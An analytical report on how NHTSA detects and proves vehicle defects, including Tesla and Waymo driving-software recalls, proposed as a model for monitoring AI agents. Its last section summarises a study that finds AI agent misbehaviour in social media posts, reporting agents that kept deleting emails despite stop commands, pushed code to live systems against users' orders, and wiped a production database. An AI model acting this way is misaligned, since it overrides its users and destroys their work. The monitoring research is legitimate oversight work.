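Leventhal also ruled that if a part should last as long as the vehicle, the government can make its initial case by proving a significant number of failures, without explaining them. The manufacturer can then try to prove that "gross abuse", meaning misuse it could not have foreseen, caused the failures. Loading one of these trucks to a total weight of 12,000 pounds would qualify, but 7,500 pounds might not, because GM had put a plate on every truck giving that figure as the maximum. The true limit with these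 wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700 pounds, depending on the tyres. Some owners had carried very heavy loads, so the court sent the case back to give GM a chance to prove gross abuse.

Under this test, developers of AI agents couldn't blame users for predictable carelessness. People give agents vague instructions and approve actions without reading them closely. A developer can foresee both, so the resulting failures would probably count as failures in normal operation.

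Manufacturers can use the abuse defence to prolong a case. Congress reduced the harm in 1974 by letting NHTSA order a provisional notice to owners during the litigation, but the manufacturer doesn't have to pay for repairs until it loses, which can leave many vehicles unrepaired. A Senate report that Leventhal cited found that about 75% of owners responded to recalls with free repairs, compared with 7.6% in one case where GM refused to pay.

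### The X-car brakes

In the next major case, over the X-cars, GM denied that its cars had failed at all, whereas nobody had disputed that a broken wheel was a failure. The X-cars were compact models that GM sold under four of its brands. The government alleged that the rear wheels of the 1980 models locked too early when the driver braked, which could make the car spin.

NHTSA sued in August 1983 without completing its own proceedings. By February 1985 it had more than 4,000 complaints that it classed as probable cases of the fault. It also had GM documents showing that test drivers had reported rear-wheel lock-ups before the cars went on sale. A GM vice-president had written, "How could we miss something so obvious?!!"

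Twelve drivers, each with at least 20 years' experience, testified that their X-cars had swung round under moderate braking, which had never happened to them in any other car. The trial judge accepted that they had lost control and assumed that the other complainants would have given similar evidence, but he still ruled for GM.

In *United States v. General Motors Corp*, Jackson (1987) reasoned that any car can skid if the driver brakes too hard for the road and tyres. The government therefore had to prove that X-cars skidded when a sound car would not have. Drivers could describe what happened but could not judge the balance between their front and rear brakes. Of the reported skids, 82.5% happened on wet, snowy or icy roads.

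Jackson relied mainly on vehicle tests. GM and NHTSA tested 302 X-cars and 528 competing cars, and found that the X-cars were less likely to lock their rear wheels first. No test reproduced the skids that owners had described or found a mechanical cause. Accident records also showed that X-cars were no more likely than similar cars to be in skidding accidents. NHTSA objected that drivers cause so many accidents that a rare brake fault would not show up in the totals.

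The government appealed and lost again in 1988. It argued that the unusually high rate of complaints pointed to a fault even if individual drivers could not diagnose it. Starr rejected this largely because of publicity that NHTSA had created. In January 1983 the agency had given television networks film of an X-car spinning out of control, and an estimated 53 million people saw it. NHTSA did not tell the networks that it had arranged for the car to skid on a slippery surface and had told the driver not to correct the skid by steering or easing off the brakes.

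In the two weeks after the broadcast, GM and NHTSA received more reports of skidding X-cars than in the previous three and a half years. NHTSA had judged most of a sample of complaints consistent with rear-wheel lock-up, and 91% of those mentioned the bad publicity.

Before the broadcast, GM and NHTSA had received 124 skidding complaints about 611,651 X-cars of the types still on the road after GM's two recalls, or about 20 per 100,000 cars. That was similar to the rate for other cars that NHTSA had investigated without finding a defect. But the comparison favoured GM, because the recalls had covered the versions that drew most of the complaints. Cars with manual transmissions, all of which GM eventually recalled, had a complaint rate nearly nine times that of the automatics. The government might have had a stronger case against those versions alone, but it had set out to prove a defect in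 every 1980 X-car.

Starr limited the ruling to the facts of the case. He did not rule out proving a defect with complaints alone or require NHTSA to find an engineering cause. But when an event has many ordinary causes, a judge may count the lack of an engineering explanation against the government. To win such a case, NHTSA would probably need either an engineering cause or a clearly abnormal failure rate that publicity could not explain. After losing, NHTSA closed three other investigations of rear-brake lock-up because they were similar.

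Complaints about AI agents would include both kinds of event. An agent that buys something after its user told it not to buy anything has plainly failed, like a wheel that breaks. But any agent could misread an ambiguous request, so investigators would need to give the same request to similar agents and compare how often each one misread it.

### The ARC inflators

An airbag inflator that bursts has clearly failed, and the driver is not to blame. NHTSA and ARC Automotive, a Tennessee supplier, disagree about whether a handful of such failures among tens of millions of inflators amounts to a defect.

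An inflator is a metal canister that fills the airbag with gas in a crash. If the gas can't escape properly, the canister can burst and throw metal into the car. ODI opened a preliminary evaluation in July 2015 after two ruptures, in 2009 and 2014. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in August 2016, after another rupture in Canada. NHTSA came to suspect that welding debris, called weld slag, could block the opening the gas escapes through.

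On 27 April 2023, ODI asked ARC to recall 67 million inflators made over 18 years, about 11 million of them by another company, Delphi. Seven had ruptured in vehicles in the United States. ARC Automotive (2023) refused in a letter two weeks later, arguing that a legal defect means more than the "occasional or isolated failures" that occur in any mass production. Nobody had confirmed weld slag as the cause of any of the seven ruptures, and investigators had ruled it out in two. Where there was an identifiable cause, ARC blamed one-off manufacturing faults. Vehicle makers had already recalled the affected batches, and tests on other inflators from those batches had found no others that were defective.

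ARC also cited a test programme it had completed in 2018, in which it fired 918 inflators from scrapped vehicles, 459 of each of two designs. NHTSA's statisticians had chosen the number, and none of the inflators burst.

Finally, ARC argued that the law makes vehicle manufacturers responsible for recalling defective original parts, so NHTSA could not compel a supplier to recall them.

NHTSA went ahead later in 2023, issuing an initial decision that the inflators were defective and holding a public meeting in October. In 2024 it issued a supplemental decision that confirmed the finding and extended it to the vehicles containing the inflators, so that a recall order could also cover the carmakers. By then the dispute involved roughly 50 million inflators. According to CBT News, several carmakers objected that none of the millions of inflators in their own vehicles had ruptured. NHTSA replied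 that only a crash would reveal which inflators would fail, and that the law did not allow that risk.

### One set of ruptures, several rates

The failure rate depends on what the ruptures are divided by. The table uses the seven ruptures NHTSA had identified by April 2023 and an invented figure for the share of inflators that have deployed.

| What is counted | Ruptures | Number counted | Rate |
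|---|---|---|---|
| Inflators in the 2023 request | 7 | 67 million | 1 in 9.6 million |
| Inflators in the later dispute | 7 | About 50 million | 1 in 7.1 million |
| Inflators that have deployed, if 5% have | 7 | 2.5 million | 1 in 357,000 |

ARC bases its argument on the rupture rate per inflator. With one rupture for every 9.6 million inflators, a random manufacturing fault seems a reasonable explanation. But most inflators never deploy, and one that has sat unused for 15 years might still rupture in a crash, so deployments are a better measure of exposure. The rupture rate per deployment is necessarily higher, and the driver gets no warning. This makes NHTSA's position easier to understand, although one rupture in several hundred thousand deployments would still be rare.

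ARC test-fired too few inflators to rule out a rare defect. If 1% of inflators of one design were faulty, the chance of firing 459 without a rupture would be just under 1%. The test therefore showed, with 99% confidence, that fewer than 1% of that design would rupture. But 1% of 67 million inflators is 670,000. To rule out a rate as low as one in 100,000 with the same confidence, ARC would have had to fire about 460,000 inflators without a rupture.

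The carmakers' clean records are also weak evidence. If the seven ruptures were spread randomly across 50 million inflators, a company with five million of them would average 0.7 ruptures and would have none about half the time.

ARC has a better argument if the ruptures were clustered. Three of the seven occurred in Chevrolet Traverses from model years 2015 to 2017. In May 2023 GM decided to recall about 994,000 vehicles from model years 2014 to 2017 that contained the same variant of the inflator. If each vehicle had one of these inflators, about one in 331,000 ruptured, more than 20 times the rate across all 50 million. This fits a problem in one variant better than a defect in every inflator, though three ruptures are too few to be sure. The other four ruptures occurred in other vehicles, and without a confirmed cause nobody can say which of the remaining inflators are safe.

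The 1975 wheels ruling doesn't clearly favour either side. Inflators should last as long as the vehicle, so the government would not have to explain why they burst. Their importance to safety also lowers the number of failures it needs to show. But that case involved hundreds of documented failures, and a court could still decide that seven inflator failures were trivial.

NHTSA has not tested the question. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 the agency announced it would investigate further because of comments on its decision, and would send more information requests to ARC, vehicle manufacturers and airbag module makers. After the April 2026 order on other inflators, Sidley still described the ARC case as pending, nearly 11 years after ODI opened it.

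NHTSA acted much faster on those other inflators, which carried the mark of a Chinese company, DTN. Repairers had installed them as replacements, mostly in cars that had already crashed. NHTSA (2026) counted twelve ruptures, which killed ten people and severely injured two. The agency opened an engineering analysis in October 2025 and issued the final order on 29 April 2026. It had no list of affected vehicles, so it probably could not have calculated a failure rate.

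The same lack of records means the order may lead to few repairs. NHTSA acknowledged that a traditional recall was unlikely because importers had probably brought the inflators in illegally. The order also bans their sale. DTN denied that its inflators were in US vehicles and, according to NHTSA, suggested that the ones found might be counterfeit. Sidley thought NHTSA had moved quickly partly because it expected little legal opposition from DTN.

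### Penalties, publicity and lawsuits

Manufacturers usually recall without an order, partly because of penalties, though these were once too small to matter much. In the wheels case the maximum was $400,000, or about $2 per truck, and the trial judge imposed $100,000. Toyota's civil penalties over its pedal recalls still came to less than $5 for each repair due, but federal prosecutors later obtained far more from both Toyota and GM.

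A penalty for late reporting gives a company a reason to act before NHTSA orders anything, because the penalty can grow while the company waits, even if it eventually issues a recall. The threat depends on the government proving that there was a defect to report. When the government failed to prove one in the X-cars, Starr held that GM's two recalls had been legally voluntary, though perhaps "coerced as a practical matter". GM therefore could not be liable for doing too little in either recall.

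Publicity can force a recall faster than a court can. GM agreed to the second X-car recall 26 days after NHTSA announced its initial decision and released the film. It recalled more than 200,000 cars for a defect that the government later failed to prove. But the film also weakened NHTSA's evidence in court, because nobody could tell how many of the later complaints it had prompted. An agency that expects to rely on complaint rates should record how many complaints it has before it goes public.

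Lawsuits put pressure on manufacturers even when NHTSA finds no defect. The 1966 safety act left people free to sue, as the Oklahoma verdict against Toyota showed. Liability can also discourage a recall. ARC complained that the only purpose NHTSA's request could serve was to make it say its inflators were defective, and injured people could probably use such a statement against it. GM, which had paid heavily for its delay over the ignition switch, recalled its 994,000 vehicles even though neither it nor ARC had found the cause of the ruptures.

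## Tesla and Waymo: recalls of software that drives

An airbag inflator stays the same after it leaves the factory, so ODI can still examine one ten years later. But the software that drives a car may change every few weeks, sometimes while ODI is still counting the failures of an older version. This software is also the closest thing in NHTSA's records to an AI agent, because it acts on its surroundings without waiting for instructions and the person relying on it may not be watching.

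### Tesla's unexpected braking

In late 2021 a growing number of Tesla owners told NHTSA that their cars had braked sharply on fast roads with nothing in front of them. This "phantom braking", as owners called it, happened while the car was using adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. ODI opened a preliminary evaluation on 16 February 2022. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), NHTSA's opening document, lists 354 complaints and no crashes among an estimated 416,000 cars.

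Tesla released software updates in February and March to reduce the braking. When NHTSA (2022) wrote to the company on 4 May, the agency had 758 complaints, more than twice as many as eleven weeks earlier. ODI had just announced an investigation, and the news had probably prompted more owners to report, as it did with Toyota, so the increase is weak evidence that the updates failed. The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), notes that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media stories.

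By the end, NHTSA had 1,182 complaints from owners, and Tesla had supplied 25,731 incidents from its own records. The total without duplicates was 25,900, so the owners' complaints seem to have added only 169 incidents that Tesla had not already listed. NHTSA had heard directly from owners about fewer than 5% of the known incidents. A few cars may account for many of the incidents, because the document also counts 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers, though it does not explain which reports these belong to.

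The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds, and drivers pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA found no crashes. Some of Tesla's data was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without a recall, citing the low hazard, but said this was not a finding that no defect existed. The complaint rate was about 170 per 100,000 cars, nearly three times the rate in the Honda restart case when ODI upgraded it. The Honda failures had led to crashes or fires and two injuries.

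The preliminary evaluation took 1,594 days, against a target of 120. ODI did not send its second request for data until July 2024. NHTSA (2024) then gave Tesla until October to answer part of it, because the company had to prepare very large data sets and review incidents by hand.

### Autopilot and the drivers who were not watching

Tesla's Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. ODI began investigating in 2021 because Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier crashes, according to NHTSA (2024).

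Investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. They set aside 489, for example because Autopilot was off or another driver was at fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211, the Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to react to.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident, and the car left the road.

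At least 13 of the crashes were fatal. Owners had complained to NHTSA about only 12 of the 467.

A driver who was not watching the road has little to report beyond the crash itself, and may feel responsible for it. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 of 109 crashes with enough data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash. Where investigators could see the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

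ODI concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers' attention and that the resulting misuse was foreseeable, much as Leventhal had counted "ordinary abuse" of a truck wheel as normal operation. A comparison with similar systems supported this conclusion. When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from helping to steer. The other systems ODI tested let the driver steer and then resumed.

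ODI did not base its case on a crash rate. Tesla's cars generally sent the company crash data only when an airbag or similar device had fired, and airbags deploy in just 18% of crashes reported to police. Most of the competitors ODI asked learned of crashes mainly from customers. Tesla would therefore have learned of severe crashes that a competitor would have missed, but it would still have missed many minor ones. Comparing report counts would have mixed these differences in how companies learned of crashes with any difference in safety.

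After two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023. The company described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It sent out a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

- an optional setting that makes the car slow more noticeably if the driver cancels Autosteer by accident;
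- stricter attention checks near traffic controls on roads other than highways;
- closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings;
- larger, higher warnings on the screen of the Model 3 and Model Y.

By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That rate is well above the average for vehicle recalls.

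### Whether the Autopilot remedy worked

NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query the same day to examine the remedy. By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. It had not learned of any of them from an owner complaint, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024).

In its first tests, with the cabin camera obscured, the agency found no difference between when the attention warnings began before the update and when they began after it. The optional setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could turn it on or off while driving. Tesla had also changed one of the other four parts since the recall, altering how sensitively the car monitored drivers just after they turned Autopilot on.

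Tesla released two more updates outside the recall. One was meant to reduce skids on wet roads, and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turning lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems with Tesla before the recall, and later asked why the company had not treated the updates as part of the remedy.

Twenty crashes alone do not show whether the remedy failed, so NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage in three groups: Autopilot on with the remedy installed, Autopilot on without it, and Autopilot off. Comparing the first two groups in the same week would reduce the influence of weather and publicity, although drivers who install updates promptly may drive differently from those who delay.

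That comparison only works while enough cars lack the update, and by the end of 2024 fewer than 2% still lacked it. A manufacturer could preserve the comparison by updating cars in random order over several weeks, but this would leave some drivers with a known defect for longer.

### The Full Self-Driving investigations

Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving, which can follow a route, make turns and respond to traffic lights, but the driver must still supervise it. ODI opened an investigation into it in October 2024 after Tesla reported four crashes in which sun glare, fog or similar conditions had reduced visibility.

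The number of crashes had risen to nine by March 2026, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), no owner complaint described any of the nine. The software had either failed to detect that its cameras' view was too poor or warned the driver only just before the crash. ODI upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers 3.2 million cars (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

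In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, into Teslas that ran red lights or drove in the wrong direction. It initially covered 58 incidents and an estimated 2.9 million cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025). Owners contributed more to this investigation. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reports complaints that the cars misread traffic lights or did not stop fully, and that Tesla had neither fixed nor acknowledged the problem. Drivers can see their car run a red light and can complain even if it doesn't crash.

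NHTSA has also looked into individual crashes. In June 2026 it opened an investigation after a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that a driving assistance system was on, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026).

The table shows where the incidents in four Tesla investigations came from. Some incidents came from several sources, so the columns overlap.

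| Investigation | Vehicles | Owner complaints | Tesla's answers to NHTSA | Crash-reporting order or media | Total without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected braking, at closing in 2026 | 695,000 | 1,182 | 25,731 | None listed | 25,900 |
| Autopilot, at closing in 2024 | 2,031,220 | 12 | 259 | 421 | 467 |
| Autopilot remedy, at opening in 2024 | 2,031,220 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, at upgrade in 2026 | 2,410,002 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 |

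Owners complained most about unexpected braking, the fault that did the least harm. It startled drivers who were awake, unhurt and sure that the car was to blame. NHTSA learned of the crashes mainly through a federal order that requires companies to report them, so even the column that combines reports under the order with media reports consists largely of Tesla's own reports.

Complaints can still start an investigation when drivers can feel the fault. Owners of 2023 Teslas told NHTSA that their steering had become heavy or failed, and ODI opened an investigation. Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars in early 2025 and fixed them with a remote update, according to Quartz (2026).

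### Robotaxis without an owner at the wheel

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, owns the cars it operates. A passenger may not notice a traffic violation, and the cars often drive empty between fares. Other road users can complain to NHTSA, but someone who sees a robotaxi break the law is probably more likely to call the police or post a video.

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required carmakers and robotaxi operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver assistance system was on within the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a driver assistance crash only because a vehicle needed towing. According to School Bus Fleet, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy defended the change as a way to make the industry more competitive,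 while safety advocates said it weakened accountability.

The order can bring a case to ODI quickly. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told ODI the same day and filed the required report five days later, and NHTSA opened an investigation (NHTSA, 2026).

But the order covers only crashes, so a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not trigger a report. Outsiders have to supply evidence of such violations. In October 2026, NHTSA was reviewing a defect petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

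### When the company holds the evidence

The order also depends on companies reporting fully. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise had video of the dragging but left it out of its first reports to NHTSA.

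California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. The dragging was the part of the crash that most clearly involved Cruise's software. A regulator who read only the first reports could have concluded that the human driver was to blame and that the software had been unable to stop the car in time.

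The company itself can also lack evidence. Tesla told ODI that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with Full Self-Driving on, and ODI thought this could have led to under-reporting. Outsiders have access to even less evidence. Electrek criticised Tesla for withholding the video, software version and driver-monitoring data from a fatal crash as confidential business information. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter telling NHTSA that gaps in its data made it hard to check Tesla's claims that Full Self-Driving is safer than human drivers.

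### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus, close to children who were getting off. A local television station, WXIA-TV, aired video of a Waymo passing a school bus that month, according to Michigan Public (2025). ODI opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October, citing one media report and no complaints. ODI wrote that other incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

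School districts found the violations. The district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 by November, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. Some school buses carry cameras that film any vehicle passing the extended stop arm. This footage does not depend on a witness deciding to report, as complaints do, so a district that reviews it can catch nearly every violation involving those buses. It does not cover places where buses have no cameras.

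Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After stopping for a school bus, a car could then wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives this account, along with the dates on which the company acted:

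| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the faulty release widely |
| 22 September | First known incident, which Waymo found through its own monitoring |
| October | Engineers examine a rise in violations and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send out a fix early |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 2 December | Its safety board decides on a recall |
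| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo knew of 12 police citations for illegally passing school buses and no collisions. It said the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin district replied that five of the violations had happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since the roll-out didn't finish until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools while children were arriving and leaving. On 24 November ODI's director emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall for it. NHTSA later published the email.

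The violations continued after the fix had reached every car. By mid-January 2026, the Austin school district had counted 24 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, examined a violation from 12 January.

In that case the empty car stopped correctly, then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally. A witness would have seen much the same thing as in September, but the immediate cause was a person's wrong answer, which the November update was not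 designed to prevent.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school-bus violations the agency had identified came after Waymo completed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reported Waymo's statement that it had received no school-bus citations since March.

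The fix did not end the violations, but it may have made them rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and roughly 38 school weeks passed between the replacement and the query. If the weekly number of violations had not changed, about four-fifths of them would have come after the fix. If only just over half did, the weekly number fell by about three-quarters. Any growth in Waymo's mileage would make the drop per mile larger.

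### What a recall adds to an update

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in February 2023 that it was "anachronistic and just flat wrong" to call an over-the-air update a recall. Such an update does differ from a recall in the everyday sense, because the owner does not take the car anywhere. Waymo's recall was even more unusual, because the company had fixed every car 23 days before it filed the recall. Its report lists no owners to notify, since Waymo owned all the cars.

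The law, however, requires a recall for a safety defect even if the fix arrives remotely. Waymo's recall filing made public a description of the fault and a dated chronology. NHTSA can use these to examine whether the later violations had the same cause and whether the company acted in time. Tesla's 2022 braking updates were not part of a recall, so the company did not have to file the same information about them.

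A recall also lets NHTSA revisit a defect later. Because Tesla had told the agency what the Autopilot remedy was supposed to correct, the agency could ask why a driver could switch part of it off. A company may also have to file a recall report before it has a complete fix. In May 2026 Waymo recalled software that might slow a car for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the cars had received only an interim remedy.

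The company writes the defect description, which can limit what the recall covers. In its report, Waymo attributed the defect to the software's calculation that the car was in the way. If later violations came from remote workers' mistakes, Waymo could say it had fixed the recalled defect even though its cars were still passing school buses. NHTSA avoided this problem in its November query by asking both whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents.

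Some safety updates are made without a recall. In April 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation of a feature that lets owners move a parked Tesla remotely. It had found only low-speed incidents and thought Tesla's software changes had sufficiently addressed the risk (Goytia 2026, *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates*). Companies can also act on complaints long before a regulator does. In October 2021 users of a new test version of Full Self-Driving complained of false collision warnings. Tesla withdrew it less than a day after release and restored the previous version, according to InsideEVs.

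### Counting failures while the software changes

A company can deploy and replace a faulty release in less time than the 120 days ODI targets for a preliminary evaluation. Waymo finished replacing its faulty release 89 days after deploying it. When ODI sent its formal questions on 3 December, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), no Waymo car was still running the release that had prompted the investigation.

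Short-lived versions also make it hard to tell whether an update has helped. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in October 2025, and commits one violation per million miles (an invented rate). The company then releases an update that halves the rate. The last column shows how often an update with no effect would produce a count as low as the one in the column before it.

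| Time on the new version | Violations expected with no improvement | Violations expected at half the rate | Chance of so few with no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 4 | 2 | 24% |
| 4 weeks | 8 | 4 | 10% |
| 10 weeks | 20 | 10 | 1% |

After two weeks, the lower count could easily be luck. Ten weeks of data would almost rule that out, but a company that updates its software every two weeks will have released four more versions by then. Investigators could combine the data from all five versions, but the average would hide any version that made the problem worse. Rarer failures take even longer to assess, since one that happens once per 100 million miles would occur about once a year in this fleet.

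The same difficulty would arise with AI agents, whose developers can replace a model or change its instructions without users noticing. A developer could record which version handled each session, and so count how often each version was used and how often it failed. A user who complains usually cannot say which version was involved, and a regulator may not know either, as in ODI's investigation of Tesla. Tesla began developing a fix for Full Self-Driving's poor-visibility problem in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the fix might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, 17 months into the investigation, ODI still did not know when Tesla had released the fix or which cars had it.

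## The Loss of Control Observatory: finding agent misbehaviour in social media posts

The Loss of Control Observatory searches the social network X for posts about AI agents misbehaving and counts the incidents they describe. Someone whose car stalls can complain to NHTSA, but someone whose AI agent deletes their files may just post a screenshot on social media. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research group in London, runs the project with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The work closely resembles ODI's complaint screening, but the Observatory cannot demand a developer's records or order a repair.

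Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe the method and what it found between October 2025 and March 2026. They looked for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted incidents with only one of the two elements, where an AI system either acted against its user's wishes or hid what it was doing. They chose X because many people who use AI at work post there and some earlier incidents had first come to light there.

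### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers began with a keyword search for posts that mentioned AI and contained either words that suggested misbehaviour, such as "rogue" or "without permission", or a sign of alarm, such as "holy crap" or a skull emoji. Each post also needed an image or a link to a shared chat, because they wanted a record of what the AI system had done as well as the user's description.

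A cheap language model then rated how likely each post was to show a real incident. The researchers told it to include borderline posts, because later stages could not recover any post it rejected. It still removed 94.6% of the posts.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and the text in their images, and scored each post from 0 to 9. This time the researchers told the model to be cautious, by choosing the lower of two scores when unsure and treating doubtful cases as ordinary errors. It also marked down jokes, advertisements, complaints about political bias, and cases where the user had deliberately provoked the behaviour.

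The researchers counted posts that scored 5 or more. To reach 5, a post needed clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and an ordinary mistake had to be a less plausible explanation.

Finally, they merged posts about the same incident. Software grouped posts with similar summaries, then combined groups whose posts named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if the wording was similar enough. The researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts, again listing Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool.

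| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed the first screen | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

These shares are far smaller than the 43% of complaints that ODI reviewed further in 2019, mainly because people write to NHTSA to report a problem, whereas most of the posts that matched the search were not meant as reports.

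The merging was imperfect. The researchers split a group of five posts about Replit, a coding tool, into five incidents. By their own descriptions, two of the five were later reports of incidents already in the group, and another was a round-up of several agents' failures. Errors like these would barely change the total, but nobody reviewed the groups of two.

The Observatory merges posts to avoid counting an incident twice, whereas ODI groups complaints to look for a common cause. The Observatory's software had combined six posts about Claude deleting data, but the researchers found that six users had lost different things between December 2025 and March 2026, so they counted six incidents. ODI would also have counted six, but would then have put them in one file to see whether they shared a cause. The Observatory's labels for products and actions could help with that, though the researchers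 used them only to remove duplicates.

The researchers did notice one pattern across incidents, in which coding agents repeatedly released code to live systems after users had forbidden it. They suggested that training a model to write code might give it an implicit goal of writing code even when told to stop. An ODI investigator would take this kind of hypothesis to the manufacturer, and an AI developer could test it.

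### How reliable the scores are

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and nine language models then rated the same posts three times each. Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

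The two experts scored 0.70 against each other. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against their consensus, the highest of the nine, and was also the most consistent across runs.

This doesn't mean the model was a better judge than the experts. The consensus was usually the average of the two experts' scores, which evens out some of their individual quirks and so is easier to agree with than either expert's scores alone. The researchers also used the same 52 posts to pick the best model and to report its score, which tends to inflate that score.

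A bigger problem is that the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour they had identified. In the real data, only 895 posts, or one in 205, scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave such a score to one in 400 of the posts it read, about 460 of the 895 would be mistakes. A test on 52 posts could easily miss an error that rare. Experts could have estimated the share of mistakes by scoring a random sample of the 895, but the researchers' manual review concentrated on high scores and behaviours of particular interest.

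The total also depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. With a cut-off of 6, the Observatory would have counted 182.

The score combines the quality of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so a well-documented but trivial lie can pass when a very damaging deletion with a blurred screenshot may not. ODI's risk matrix has no axis for evidence quality, which investigators check separately. The Observatory's model also rated harm on a separate scale, but that rating did not decide what counted as an incident.

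### What the posts described

The most widely shared incident involved OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal agents. A user's agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails and continued despite several commands to stop. This incident accounted for 112 of the 895 posts.

In another case, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wiped the live infrastructure of an online course platform, including two and a half years of students' work. In their own account, the AI Incident Database's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), the developer admitted to being "overly reliant" on the agent and attributed the problems to how the move to a new server was carried out, rather than to the plan.

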